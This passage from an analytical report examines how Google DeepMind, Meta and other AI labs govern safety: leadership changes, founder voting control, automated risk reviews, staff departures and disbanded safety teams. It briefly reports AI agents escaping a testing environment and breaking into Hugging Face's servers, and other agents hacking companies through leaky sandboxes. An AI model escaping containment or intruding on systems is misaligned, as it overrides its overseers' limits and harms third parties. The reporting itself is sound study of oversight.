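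The head of an AI lab inside a larger company can also have direct access to the parent's chief executive. Hassabis said he spoke to Pichai "every day", according to The Next Web. No Anthropic trustee can claim to be that close to the company's important decisions. But outsiders can't tell how often those conversations changed Pichai's mind, because an executive who privately talks a colleague out of a bad idea leaves no public record. They mostly see the results, such as Google's decision in February 2025, when Hassabis still had that access, to drop its public promise not to build AI for weapons.

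Alphabet's wealth should at least put it under less pressure to lead in AI. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, calls it "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic to have the best models. He argues that Google could do very well without the best models because it also owns the chips, the cloud service and the products people already use.

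Yet Google has acted as though it has to hurry. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time because of the feeling of having to catch up. In April 2026 Sergey Brin, Google's other co-founder, addressed hundreds of employees and urged DeepMind to move faster, according to Cai. Google had promised its flagship model for June but still had not released it in August. Internal tests had shown that the model lagged behind its rivals in areas such as coding, so the delay is not an example of caution.

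Alphabet may also be getting less patient for returns on its AI spending. Its capital spending was so high by July 2026 that it reported negative free cash flow for the first time since it listed in 2004, according to *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026). This means that it spent more cash on operations and investment than it took in. Alphabet was still very profitable, and nobody there feared for its survival. But executives who have committed $205 billion to AI in one year have a strong reason to ask when the products will be ready.

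### The 2023 merger gave Hassabis more to run

For about nine years after it bought DeepMind, Google had two leading AI groups. DeepMind worked largely independently in London, and Google Brain, which Jeff Dean had co-founded in 2011, worked in California. The success of ChatGPT caught Google unprepared, and in 2023 Pichai merged the two into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive and Dean as chief scientist.

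On Hassabis's theory, this was a great success. He had failed to get DeepMind out of Google, but he now ran nearly all of Google's most important AI research. If he wanted more time to test a model, he no longer had to persuade the head of another lab with a competing model. An independent DeepMind could not have stopped Google Brain from building something reckless, even if DeepMind had refused to build it.

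But the merger also made his division responsible for Gemini, the model Google needed to defend its search engine and to sell through its cloud service. Hassabis now had both authority over the important releases and a duty to deliver them. DeepMind had once been able to ignore products, so its safety work had seldom interfered with them. After 2023, almost any decision to slow down would have cost another part of Alphabet money.

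He seems to have had little enthusiasm for that part of the job. Cai reports, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that he handed management of Gemini to his deputies soon after the project began in 2023. In 2025 Pichai gave one of them, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a second post as Google's chief AI architect, in which he reported to Pichai and worked to put Gemini into the company's products. Several people told Cai that some other DeepMind leaders lost influence in the following months, while Kavukcuoglu became the central figure in directing Gemini.

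The merger had also left researchers on two continents, which complicated decisions and frustrated people in both places, according to The Straits Times. Google responded by gathering the leaders of Gemini in California, while Hassabis stayed in London.

### August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind day to day. He became the division's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and remained head of Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu took over the division as senior vice president rather than chief executive, and reports to Pichai. He oversees Gemini, research on the most advanced models, and the teams behind the Gemini app, according to 9to5Google (2026). A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major DeepMind decisions.

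Dean and three other senior researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, left on the same day to start Discovery Loop, which is a public benefit corporation like Anthropic. Dean told *The New York Times*, as quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, that the new company might make decisions that were not in its purest financial interests. He was talking about scientific research, not safety, but after 27 years at Alphabet he evidently thought he would have more room for such decisions outside it. Alphabet remains involved through Google, which has invested in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power.

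*The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) presented the change to staff as a way for Hassabis to concentrate on larger questions. Hassabis wrote that he felt artificial general intelligence was close and he wanted time to "help influence what is to come". Kavukcuoglu assured staff that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, and added that the division "must operate with absolute intention and velocity".

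Google's spokespeople disputed most of the criticism that followed. They told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, that power was not shifting to California, and that Hassabis had taken on a larger role. In Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), a spokesperson said that Hassabis's move and Dean's departure were unrelated, although Google had announced them on the same day. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti that nobody had pushed him out. They said the change had been at least a year in the making, and that he had struggled to find satisfaction as a technology executive when what he cared about was science and preventing AI from accidentally causing catastrophic harm.

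Some of the critics work at DeepMind. Three engineers there told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters and that the lab was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Cai describes a "further erosion" of autonomy that Google had been reducing since 2014. Cai also reports that, the day after the announcement, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. Some employees also worried about researchers who had worked under the departing leaders. Those researchers had been unusually free to study things unrelated to training Gemini, and Google did not immediately say what would happen to their projects.

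These accounts are partly compatible, since Hassabis may have wanted to leave and the division may still have less protection without him. If he had been forced out, that would show that a parent can remove a safety-minded executive. If he left because he was tired of managing products, that is hardly more reassuring, because influence that rests on one person also depends on that person's health, patience and interest in the work. Anthropic's trustees can resign too, but their successors inherit the power to choose directors. Hassabis could not pass on the confidence he had earned from Pichai over the years to Kavukcuoglu, who has his own long record at DeepMind and may want to use his standing for other things.

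Hassabis still has some influence. He can presumably still speak to Pichai, and Cai reports that his new work will include research and strategy on how advanced AI affects society. Someone with no launch dates to meet might argue more freely for caution. But he will have few direct reports. In the nerve agent case, he could once have told his staff to hold the model back and explained himself to Pichai afterwards. As chairman, he would have to hear about the problem first, and then persuade Kavukcuoglu or Pichai to act.

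None of the August reporting describes Google cancelling a safety test or weakening a safeguard because Hassabis had stepped back. The critics' evidence concerns who has authority over DeepMind. The new leaders will show how they use that authority only when they face a decision in which safety is expensive.

### Page and Brin hold the deciding votes

Pichai decides who runs DeepMind, and Alphabet's board decides whether Pichai keeps his job. The board in turn depends on Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together have 52.7% of Alphabet's votes and can win any ordinary vote if they agree. Page held 27.4% in April 2026 and Brin 25.3%, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings.

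| Alphabet share class | Votes per share | Share of all stock | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, publicly traded | 1 | 48.1% | 41.1% |
| B, held almost entirely by insiders | 10 | 6.9% | 58.9% |
| C, publicly traded and used to pay staff | 0 | 45.0% | 0% |

Alphabet does not allow cumulative voting, a method that lets small shareholders concentrate their votes on one candidate. Page and Brin can therefore use their voting majority to fill every seat on the board, while Anthropic's founders, with a similar majority, can elect only three of seven directors. Page, Brin and Pichai all sit on Alphabet's board. Hassabis never had a seat, and he was not among the ten people nominated in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), even though he was then running the division on which much of the company's future depended.

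Unlike directors of a public benefit corporation, Alphabet's directors also have no legal duty to weigh a public purpose. The proxy statement describes the board's task as representing the "balanced, best interests of the shareholders as a whole". In October 2025 the board created a Risk and Compliance Committee to oversee legal, political, reputational and operational risks, and the chair's letter to shareholders linked it to the questions that new technology raises. The committee met once that year. At the annual meeting in June 2026, a Canadian group acting for a church pension plan asked Alphabet to write AI oversight into its audit committee's duties. The board opposed the proposal, arguing in part that the new committee already existed, and the proposal received 3.73% of the vote.

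The proposal to change how the board supervises AI would have failed even without Page and Brin's majority. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that, excluding Class B shares, it had about 11.5% support, compared with 37.6% for a proposal asking for a report on how Alphabet oversees the data it uses to train AI. Outside shareholders care about some aspects of AI, but few seemed to want this change in board supervision.

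Founders with this much control could protect a safety decision that other investors hated. Alphabet's shares fell 4% on the day Hassabis stepped back, and a fall of that size after a delayed model would not threaten Page and Brin's control of the company. But a person familiar with Brin's recent efforts told Cai that Brin, who has no executive title, had used his implicit power as a co-founder to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help. Many safety researchers consider that one of the most dangerous things a lab could attempt.

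## Meta: AI priorities set by one controlling shareholder

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, can control the company alone, whereas Page and Brin control Alphabet only when they agree. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), he had 60.8% of the votes on 1 April 2026, although his shares made up about 13.5% of the company.

Meta's Class B shares carry ten votes each, as Alphabet's do, and Zuckerberg holds 99.8% of them. He could convert nearly a third of his holding into Class A shares, the publicly traded class with one vote per share, sell them, and still win any ordinary vote on his own.

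Outside investors put ten proposals to Meta's annual meeting on 27 May 2026. One concerned the two share classes, and another asked for a report on the data Meta uses to train AI. The board opposed all ten and all failed, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI*. Judging by the attendance figures Meta filed afterwards, Zuckerberg held about two-thirds of the votes present, enough to defeat a proposal by roughly two to one even if every other shareholder at the meeting supported it.

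Other shareholders sometimes disagree with Zuckerberg in large numbers. According to a filing published by ICCR (2026), a coalition of mostly religious investors, a human rights proposal in 2025 won an estimated 46% or more of the vote, excluding his shares. The figure is an estimate because Meta doesn't report results by share class. A proposal for it to do so was among those that failed in 2026.

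Meta's board defends the arrangement by saying it lets directors and managers focus on the long term. This argument has some force for AI safety, since a founder whom nobody can outvote can accept a bad quarter. Eleven of the twelve directors nominated in 2026 also count as independent under Nasdaq's rules, although Meta, as a controlled company, could have chosen fewer. But independence here means having no business ties likely to distort a director's judgement. All twelve still stand for election every year, and Zuckerberg's votes decide who wins.

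Suppose the nerve agent case arose at Meta, and the head of the AI division wanted to withhold the model while Zuckerberg wanted to release it. The division head could argue, resign or appeal to the directors. The directors could order a delay or dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could vote them out at the next annual election and have their successors reappoint him. If Zuckerberg wanted the delay and everyone else wanted the release, the model would stay unreleased, and shareholders who objected to the lost revenue could do little except sell their shares.

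### From FAIR to Meta Superintelligence Labs

For years Meta's main AI lab, Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), worked more like a university department than a product team. Under Yann LeCun, it published much of its research and gave away software such as PyTorch, which people across the industry use to build models. This openness let outsiders check FAIR's results for faults. Meta also released the weights of its Llama models, and even Zuckerberg can't reverse those releases, because nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded.

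LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but doesn't share their fear of advanced AI. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He was equally calm about recent cases of AI agents hacking other companies, which he blamed on "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents.

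LeCun's complaint about sandboxes is a safety complaint, even though he considers extinction from AI a fantasy. He thinks ordinary engineering and competent supervision are enough to keep AI safe. A lab led by someone with this view had little reason to ask for a safety board, as DeepMind's founders did, or for anything like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

In 2025 Zuckerberg changed the leadership and aim of Meta's AI work. That June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, for a 49% stake. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer and took charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. In an interview translated in 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), Wang said that the labs' direction was set by a memo from Zuckerberg on "personal superintelligence", meaning powerful AI that improves each user's life.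 The deal with Scale took only five or six weeks from the first phone call.

FAIR lost ground under the new arrangement. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, according to AP's *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs* (2025). The cuts affected FAIR and the teams for AI products and infrastructure, but spared TBD Lab, a newer group that included many of Meta's most expensive recruits. FAIR and the product teams had been competing for computing power, according to R&D World, which cites CNBC. In a memo quoted in Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025), Wang told staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". Having fewer conversations may speed up a product, but conversation is often the only means a researcher has to slow one down.

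LeCun left soon afterwards. DoNews' *杨立昆*, a Chinese index of news about him, lists the first report of his plans on 11 November 2025 and his announcement by 20 November. He wanted to build systems with long-term memory and reasoning, using a different approach from the large language models Meta was betting on. One report suggested that he also disliked reporting to a much younger newcomer. His new company, AMI Labs, had raised $1.03 billion by March 2026.

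Nothing in these accounts suggests that LeCun left over safety. His departure is still relevant to Hassabis's theory that influence inside a rich company works better than formal power. LeCun had run Meta's research for years and had as much scientific prestige as anyone in the field, but he couldn't keep Zuckerberg interested in his kind of research.

### Wang's warning in November 2026

A year after LeCun's exit, Wang, Meta's most senior AI executive, warned publicly about the danger that LeCun dismisses. He was responding on 22 November 2026 to news that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over AI that improves itself without any constraint. He criticised people in the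 industry for treating superintelligence as inevitable, and said that society should not accept a "handover" to AI.

When readers reacted with alarm, Wang replied that leaders could still choose another path, and gave two examples from Meta. One was Zuckerberg's call for most computing power to go to serving customers rather than to AI that improves itself. This contrasts sharply with Brin's reported efforts at Google, though it also suits a company that plans to make its money from consumer products. Zuckerberg can drop this position without anyone else's approval.

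The other example was Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months. If safety was the reason, Meta gave up speed for caution. But Wang's interview in October suggests that the reason was product quality. He said that the team built a prototype of Muse, a personal agent that carries out tasks for its user, within two weeks in early 2026. It then spent seven months dealing with unstable models and a poor user experience, according to 虎嗅网. The two motives overlap, because an agent with access to someone's accounts has to be reliable to be safe. But a company would do most of this work anyway to avoid launching a bad product.

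Meta's dealings with AI safety specialists that year reflect less well on it. In June 2026 it hired the founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a security start-up that had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that by early October Meta was letting them go. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone attributed this to clashing work styles and said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". He added that Meta Superintelligence Labs was still focused on safety, alignment and the risks of its most advanced models.

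Four months is too short for outsiders to tell whether the newcomers had raised unwelcome concerns or simply didn't fit in. Meta had already broken up its Responsible AI team in 2023, so this was at least the second time it had dispersed a group hired to make its AI safer, and no trustee or outside committee had the authority to ask why.

More than 200 of the labs' researchers report directly to Wang, according to 虎嗅网. This could make it easier for those who remain to raise a dangerous fault, because they don't have to go through a middle manager, or harder, because they have to compete with 200 colleagues for the attention of someone who also has to deliver Meta's models.

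### Who reviews the risks

Meta has had a safety framework for its most advanced models since 2025, but most of its risk reviews concern new features in its apps. For years, people did nearly all of these reviews. Before a change to Instagram, WhatsApp or Facebook went live, reviewers considered whether it might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread false information.

In May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews, including some in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*). A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" listing the risks the software had identified and the requirements to meet before launch.

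Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and would keep human experts for "novel and complex issues", according to TipRanks' *Meta plans to automate many of product risk assessments, NPR reports*. It also said it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme and that the changes would streamline decisions. A reasonable argument for automating low-risk decisions is that reviewers who are busy with trivial changes to a button have less time for a chatbot that talks to teenagers. One person NPR interviewed thought a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, because "humans can only do so much in a period of time", but added that people should check the systems.

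The disagreement is largely about who decides that a case is low-risk. If the decision depends on a questionnaire, the people who want to launch the feature supply much of the evidence, and they may not recognise a new kind of hazard in their own work. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, argues in *Does Meta care about user safety?* that AI can't accurately judge risks that depend on how people and technology interact, and that Meta changed its chatbots' rules on sexual conversations with minors only after several news outlets had exposed them. A former Meta executive also said the new system would create higher risks, according to the title of TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*.

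Even accurate software would weaken the reviewers, because an instant decision means that most launches no longer have to wait for them.

Meta ended its fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hate speech not long before staff learned of the new system, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, The Public's Radio's copy of the same NPR report. NPR linked these changes to Zuckerberg's efforts to win favour with President Trump, whose election he had called a "cultural tipping point". Meta had presented fact-checking and content rules as ways to keep users safe. Zuckerberg could reverse much of that policy within months of an election, for reasons that had as much to do with politics as with any new evidence about harm.

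Privacy is better protected because an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission has required Meta to carry out privacy reviews of product changes since 2012. Zuckerberg can't use his voting control to remove this requirement. A board committee chooses an outside assessor, who examines the privacy programme every two years. The same committee oversees Meta's compliance on generative AI, but the proxy statement describes no outside assessor for the safety of its models.

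Courts can also punish Meta after the event. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million for misleading users about the safety of its platforms while sexual predators targeted children there, according to ICCR. At its reported 2025 rate of profit, Meta earns that much in less than two days. The more than 2,000 cases still pending could cost it far more.

### The case for a controller, and the case against

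Meta can afford to be careful. It reported revenue of $201 billion and an operating profit of $83 billion for 2025 (Meta, 2026). It could shelve a model for a year and still pay its staff, which Larkfield could not. Zuckerberg has also shown that he will change course when a plan isn't working. In 2026 Meta considered cutting some teams by up to 60% and giving the work to AI. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta cancelled the second round of layoffs after four months because its AI agents had performed worse than expected. A founder with less control might have pressed on for fear of looking weak to investors.

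The same freedom let Zuckerberg bet heavily on AI with little evidence that it would pay off. In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), an October 2026 interview, he recalled deciding to spend $100 billion or more although "we haven't seen the models yet". *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta's finance chief had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Meta now expects to invest between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026, at least two-thirds of its 2025 revenue. Nobody thinks this will bankrupt the company, but Zuckerberg has staked so much on AI products that he will find it harder to hold one back.

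Meta's defenders can also say that it is more honest than its rivals, since it has no safety-first promise to break. This is a fair point about hypocrisy, but it doesn't make Meta's models safer. When a company breaks a public promise, staff and journalists can quote that promise. Without one, people who object to a decision at Meta have to persuade Zuckerberg that it is wrong.

Alphabet's founders have similar power, but DeepMind's founders attached safety conditions when they sold their company. FAIR never had the chance to negotiate such conditions, because Facebook created it.

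Outside rules could provide the resistance that Meta lacks, but Zuckerberg has argued that the companies developing AI should set the pace themselves, which at Meta would leave it to him (전, 2026, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*). Even if he lost his majority, the company might not change direction quickly, because its directors will move to staggered terms, like those planned at Anthropic, if Class B shares ever fall below half of the total vote. Most of the directors he leaves on the board would then remain after the first annual meeting.

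## The view that founders and staff are what hold a lab to its priorities

Another theory is that a lab keeps to its priorities because its staff can resign if it doesn't. Even Mark Zuckerberg, who can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders, can't stop a researcher from resigning. A lab that hires people because they worry about AI has in effect promised them that it will act on that worry. If it breaks the promise, they can leave, and the lab may struggle to replace them because few people know how to build the most capable models. On this theory, managers who understand that risk will keep the promise even if no law or trustee makes them.

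Suppose 12 of Larkfield's 100 researchers joined because of the eight-week testing rule, and three of the 12 run the training of its new models. The managers could replace the other nine by the summer, but they could not produce the next model without those three. If they believe that cutting the tests would drive the three away, they will keep the rule even if it means losing the impatient customer. The prospect of losing the three doesn't protect the rule if they hear about the cut only after the release, or if they care less about testing than they said at their job interviews.

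### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this kind of pressure in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Managers lose something when people leave, but they don't learn what went wrong. They can learn that from complaints, but may ignore them if they think the complainers will never leave. Loyalty can help by keeping people there long enough to complain.

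Hirschman started by asking why Nigeria's railways did not improve even though they were losing freight to lorries. He concluded that the customers who minded bad service most, and who would otherwise have complained the loudest, had been the first to switch. The lost revenue hardly troubled the managers either, because the government covered the railways' losses.

The same thing can happen at an AI lab, where the researchers who worry most about a decision are likely to resign first. If six of Larkfield's 12 leave over the shorter tests and managers replace them with people who don't mind, the next cut will meet half as much resistance. Each resignation may be justified, but they can still speed up the drift the researchers were protesting.

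A rich parent company such as Alphabet can absorb the losses when people leave, much as the Nigerian government did, but its money does not always keep them. Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the design behind modern language models, along with part of his start-up's team. He still left for OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

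Staff who stay and object can also lose influence. Hirschman discussed officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in President Johnson's administration. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official dissenters, which made their objections predictable and easy to discount. A safety researcher who asks for more time before every release may be discounted in the same way.

### Who stays at Anthropic

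Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI to start it, and all of them are still at the company, which is unusual. In July 2026, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder within a year to leave Thinking Machines Lab, a well-funded start-up in the same small field, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth should give them less financial reason to drop a safety commitment. But each founder would still keep a fifth, or about 48 million shares. Founders who plan to give the rest to good causes also have a reason to want a higher share price, because the causes would receive more.

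If shared beliefs keep the rest of the staff at a lab, other companies should find it hard to lure those people away. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose database covers more than 650 million professionals, measured retention at each lab. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains that the figures give the share of people who joined between 2021 and early 2023 and were still there two years later. In August, Fortune (2026) reported newer data from the research firm Zeki on how many people in research and advanced engineering a lab hires for each one who leaves.

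| Organisation | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki, in Fortune) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 |

Anthropic leads on both measures, but its retention rate is only two percentage points higher than DeepMind's, which is weak evidence that a mission-driven independent lab keeps its staff much better than a division of Google. Meta's low figure probably partly reflects the more than 20,000 jobs it cut in 2022 and 2023, since the database does not distinguish workers who were dismissed from those who resigned.

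Anthropic scores far higher on Zeki's ratio of hires to departures, but the ratio depends heavily on how fast a lab is growing. If two labs each lose a tenth of their researchers in a year, one that grows from 1,000 researchers to 3,000 loses 100, hires 2,100 and scores 21, while one that grows from 5,000 to 5,500 loses 500, hires 1,000 and scores 2. DeepMind's figure is also for the third quarter of 2026, while the comparison figures are for 2025. The fall in DeepMind's ratio, from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, is more informative, although slower hiring could explain part of it.

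SignalFire also found that for each engineer who went from Anthropic to OpenAI, about eight moved in the opposite direction. Between Anthropic and DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to one in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire expected some of this, since Anthropic was the fashionable new start-up and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) adds that small headcounts and short histories make it hard to judge how well start-ups keep people.

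These figures don't show why anyone moved. Safety-minded researchers did go to Anthropic. For example, Carlini (2025) wrote in *Career Update* that leaving DeepMind for Anthropic after seven years was a way to continue research on adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers fool models. The most important change Carlini named at Google was the merger of Google Brain into DeepMind. But people also change labs for better computers, more interesting colleagues or more money.

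The summer of 2025 was a better test of whether pay decides if researchers stay. Zuckerberg was personally making very large offers to researchers at rival labs, and Dario Amodei refused to match them. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports that he called matching them unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. He also said employees were staying anyway. This is evidence of loyalty, although the people who stayed also held shares in a company whose value was rising fast.

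Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team, which did some of the work the company cares about most. He resigned in February 2026 and published a letter to colleagues. *Anthropic 'Head of the Safeguards Research Team' Resigns*, by armageddonprose, put the existential threat from AI in its headline, but the letter covered more than that. Sharma wrote that the world faced several connected crises, mentioned plans to study poetry, and said that people at Anthropic constantly felt pressure to "set aside what matters most".

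The letter did not identify a broken commitment or an unsafe release, so it can't establish whether Anthropic had drifted. It had the weakness Hirschman saw in exit, because readers learned that something was wrong but not what to fix. It also shows a limit of the retention figures, since Zeki counts the head of a safeguards team as one departure, which any 22 new engineers offset.

### What companies did with their safety teams

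A company can also weaken a team of worried employees by breaking it up or moving it. The effect depends on whom the team reports to afterwards, how much access it has to new models, and whether product teams have to wait for its answer.

| Team | Reporting line after the change | Access to models and computing power | Power to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment (May 2024) | Various research groups | Short of computing power even before the change | No formal power known |
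| OpenAI, AGI Readiness (October 2024) | Various teams | Needed little for its advisory work | No formal power known |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment (early 2026) | Various teams | Needed little for its work on communication | No formal power known |
| Meta, Responsible AI (November 2023) | Mostly the generative AI product group | Probably closer to the models | Had to persuade product teams |
| Google, AI responsibility (September 2026) | Global affairs | Staff expect to see less | Google has launch reviews, but the team's say in them is unclear |

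OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dispersed the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported soon afterwards, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the 20% of computing power it was promised and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI continued to do alignment research, but it had made an unusually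 precise promise, and the researchers who depended on it could not make the company keep it. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, which probably made Anthropic more careful and OpenAI less so.

OpenAI later dissolved two smaller groups. AGI Readiness advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for more capable AI. It was disbanded in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, left to write more freely. Mission Alignment, a group of about seven people, explained the company's purpose to staff and the public until early 2026, when its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist. OpenAI lost people whose role was to ask awkward questions, but their departure did not remove a required check, since neither group's main job was testing models before release.

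Meta's Responsible AI team had studied harms such as biased results since 2019. When Meta split it up in November 2023, most members joined the group building generative AI products. Meta said they would continue to support responsible development across the company. Working beside the engineers could have let them catch faults sooner, but they now reported to managers who had products to launch. Even before the split, according to press reports at the time, the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before other teams would adopt its proposals.

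Google has moved such teams both closer to its model builders and further from them. In 2024 its Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against the company's AI principles, lost its leader and was restructured, according to OODA Loop. That team was in the global affairs division. That April, Pichai moved other responsible AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", he wrote in Google's *Building for our AI future*.

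DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Google was moving about 90 people working on AI responsibility from DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, says staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and managers refused.

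Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. Separating testers from the people whose work they test can be justified. If this team found that Gemini gave real help with a nerve agent, the head of global affairs, who doesn't share DeepMind's launch targets, could take the result to Pichai. But that executive also has to defend Google's reputation before governments, and an alarming test result makes that harder. The move would have been more convincing as an attempt to make the testers independent if Google had sent the team to a board committee.

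Google's reasons in 2024 also count against its decision in 2026. In 2024, Pichai presented closeness to the models as an advantage, and staff now fear losing it. Google may have learned something between the two decisions that made the central team look better, but in its published reply it described only the benefit it expects.

The move does not necessarily make it easier to launch an unsafe model. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) says that experts review AI launches to confirm that they meet the company's standards. If product teams must pass such a review, the check remains in place wherever the testers sit, but it will work less well if the testers hear about new abilities late. The refused transfers are a bad sign here, because people who wanted to stay near the models had to either accept the new arrangement or find another employer.

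### The dismissals at OpenAI

Staff can speak up only if they know what they may say and to whom. OpenAI's treatment of three safety researchers in October 2026 made this much less clear.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company did not say what they had shared. The newspaper later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

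The researchers gave their account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in their own posts. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate an incident in which its agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR published its report in late August. Korbak said talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI had given him no further details.

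Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above the company's short-term interests.

OpenAI responded on 9 October that its investigation had found clear violations and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that its work requires a high degree of trust. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators.

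Both accounts could be largely true. The researchers may have been trying to help METR do its job and still have passed on something OpenAI was entitled to protect, such as a security weakness that another attacker could use. A company that gives evaluators access has to be able to control what they receive. But OpenAI was also the subject of METR's investigation, so it had an interest in what its staff told METR. Until OpenAI explains which rule the researchers broke and roughly how, outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was a fair penalty.

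The effect on other employees depends less on who was right. A safety researcher at OpenAI who notices that an outside evaluator has missed something now has to guess whether pointing it out is part of the job or a reason for dismissal, and most people will be cautious. The three warned in their letter that the company's internal and external statements about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

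### Alex Turner's campaign at Google

Alex Turner spent about three months trying to change Google's mind before resigning from DeepMind. He first opposed the company's sales to immigration agencies. In February 2026 he began opposing the possibility that Google would let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, including autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a plan that closely resembles the Larkfield example. Turner reasoned that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen to ten stars it could not replace, or even to one.

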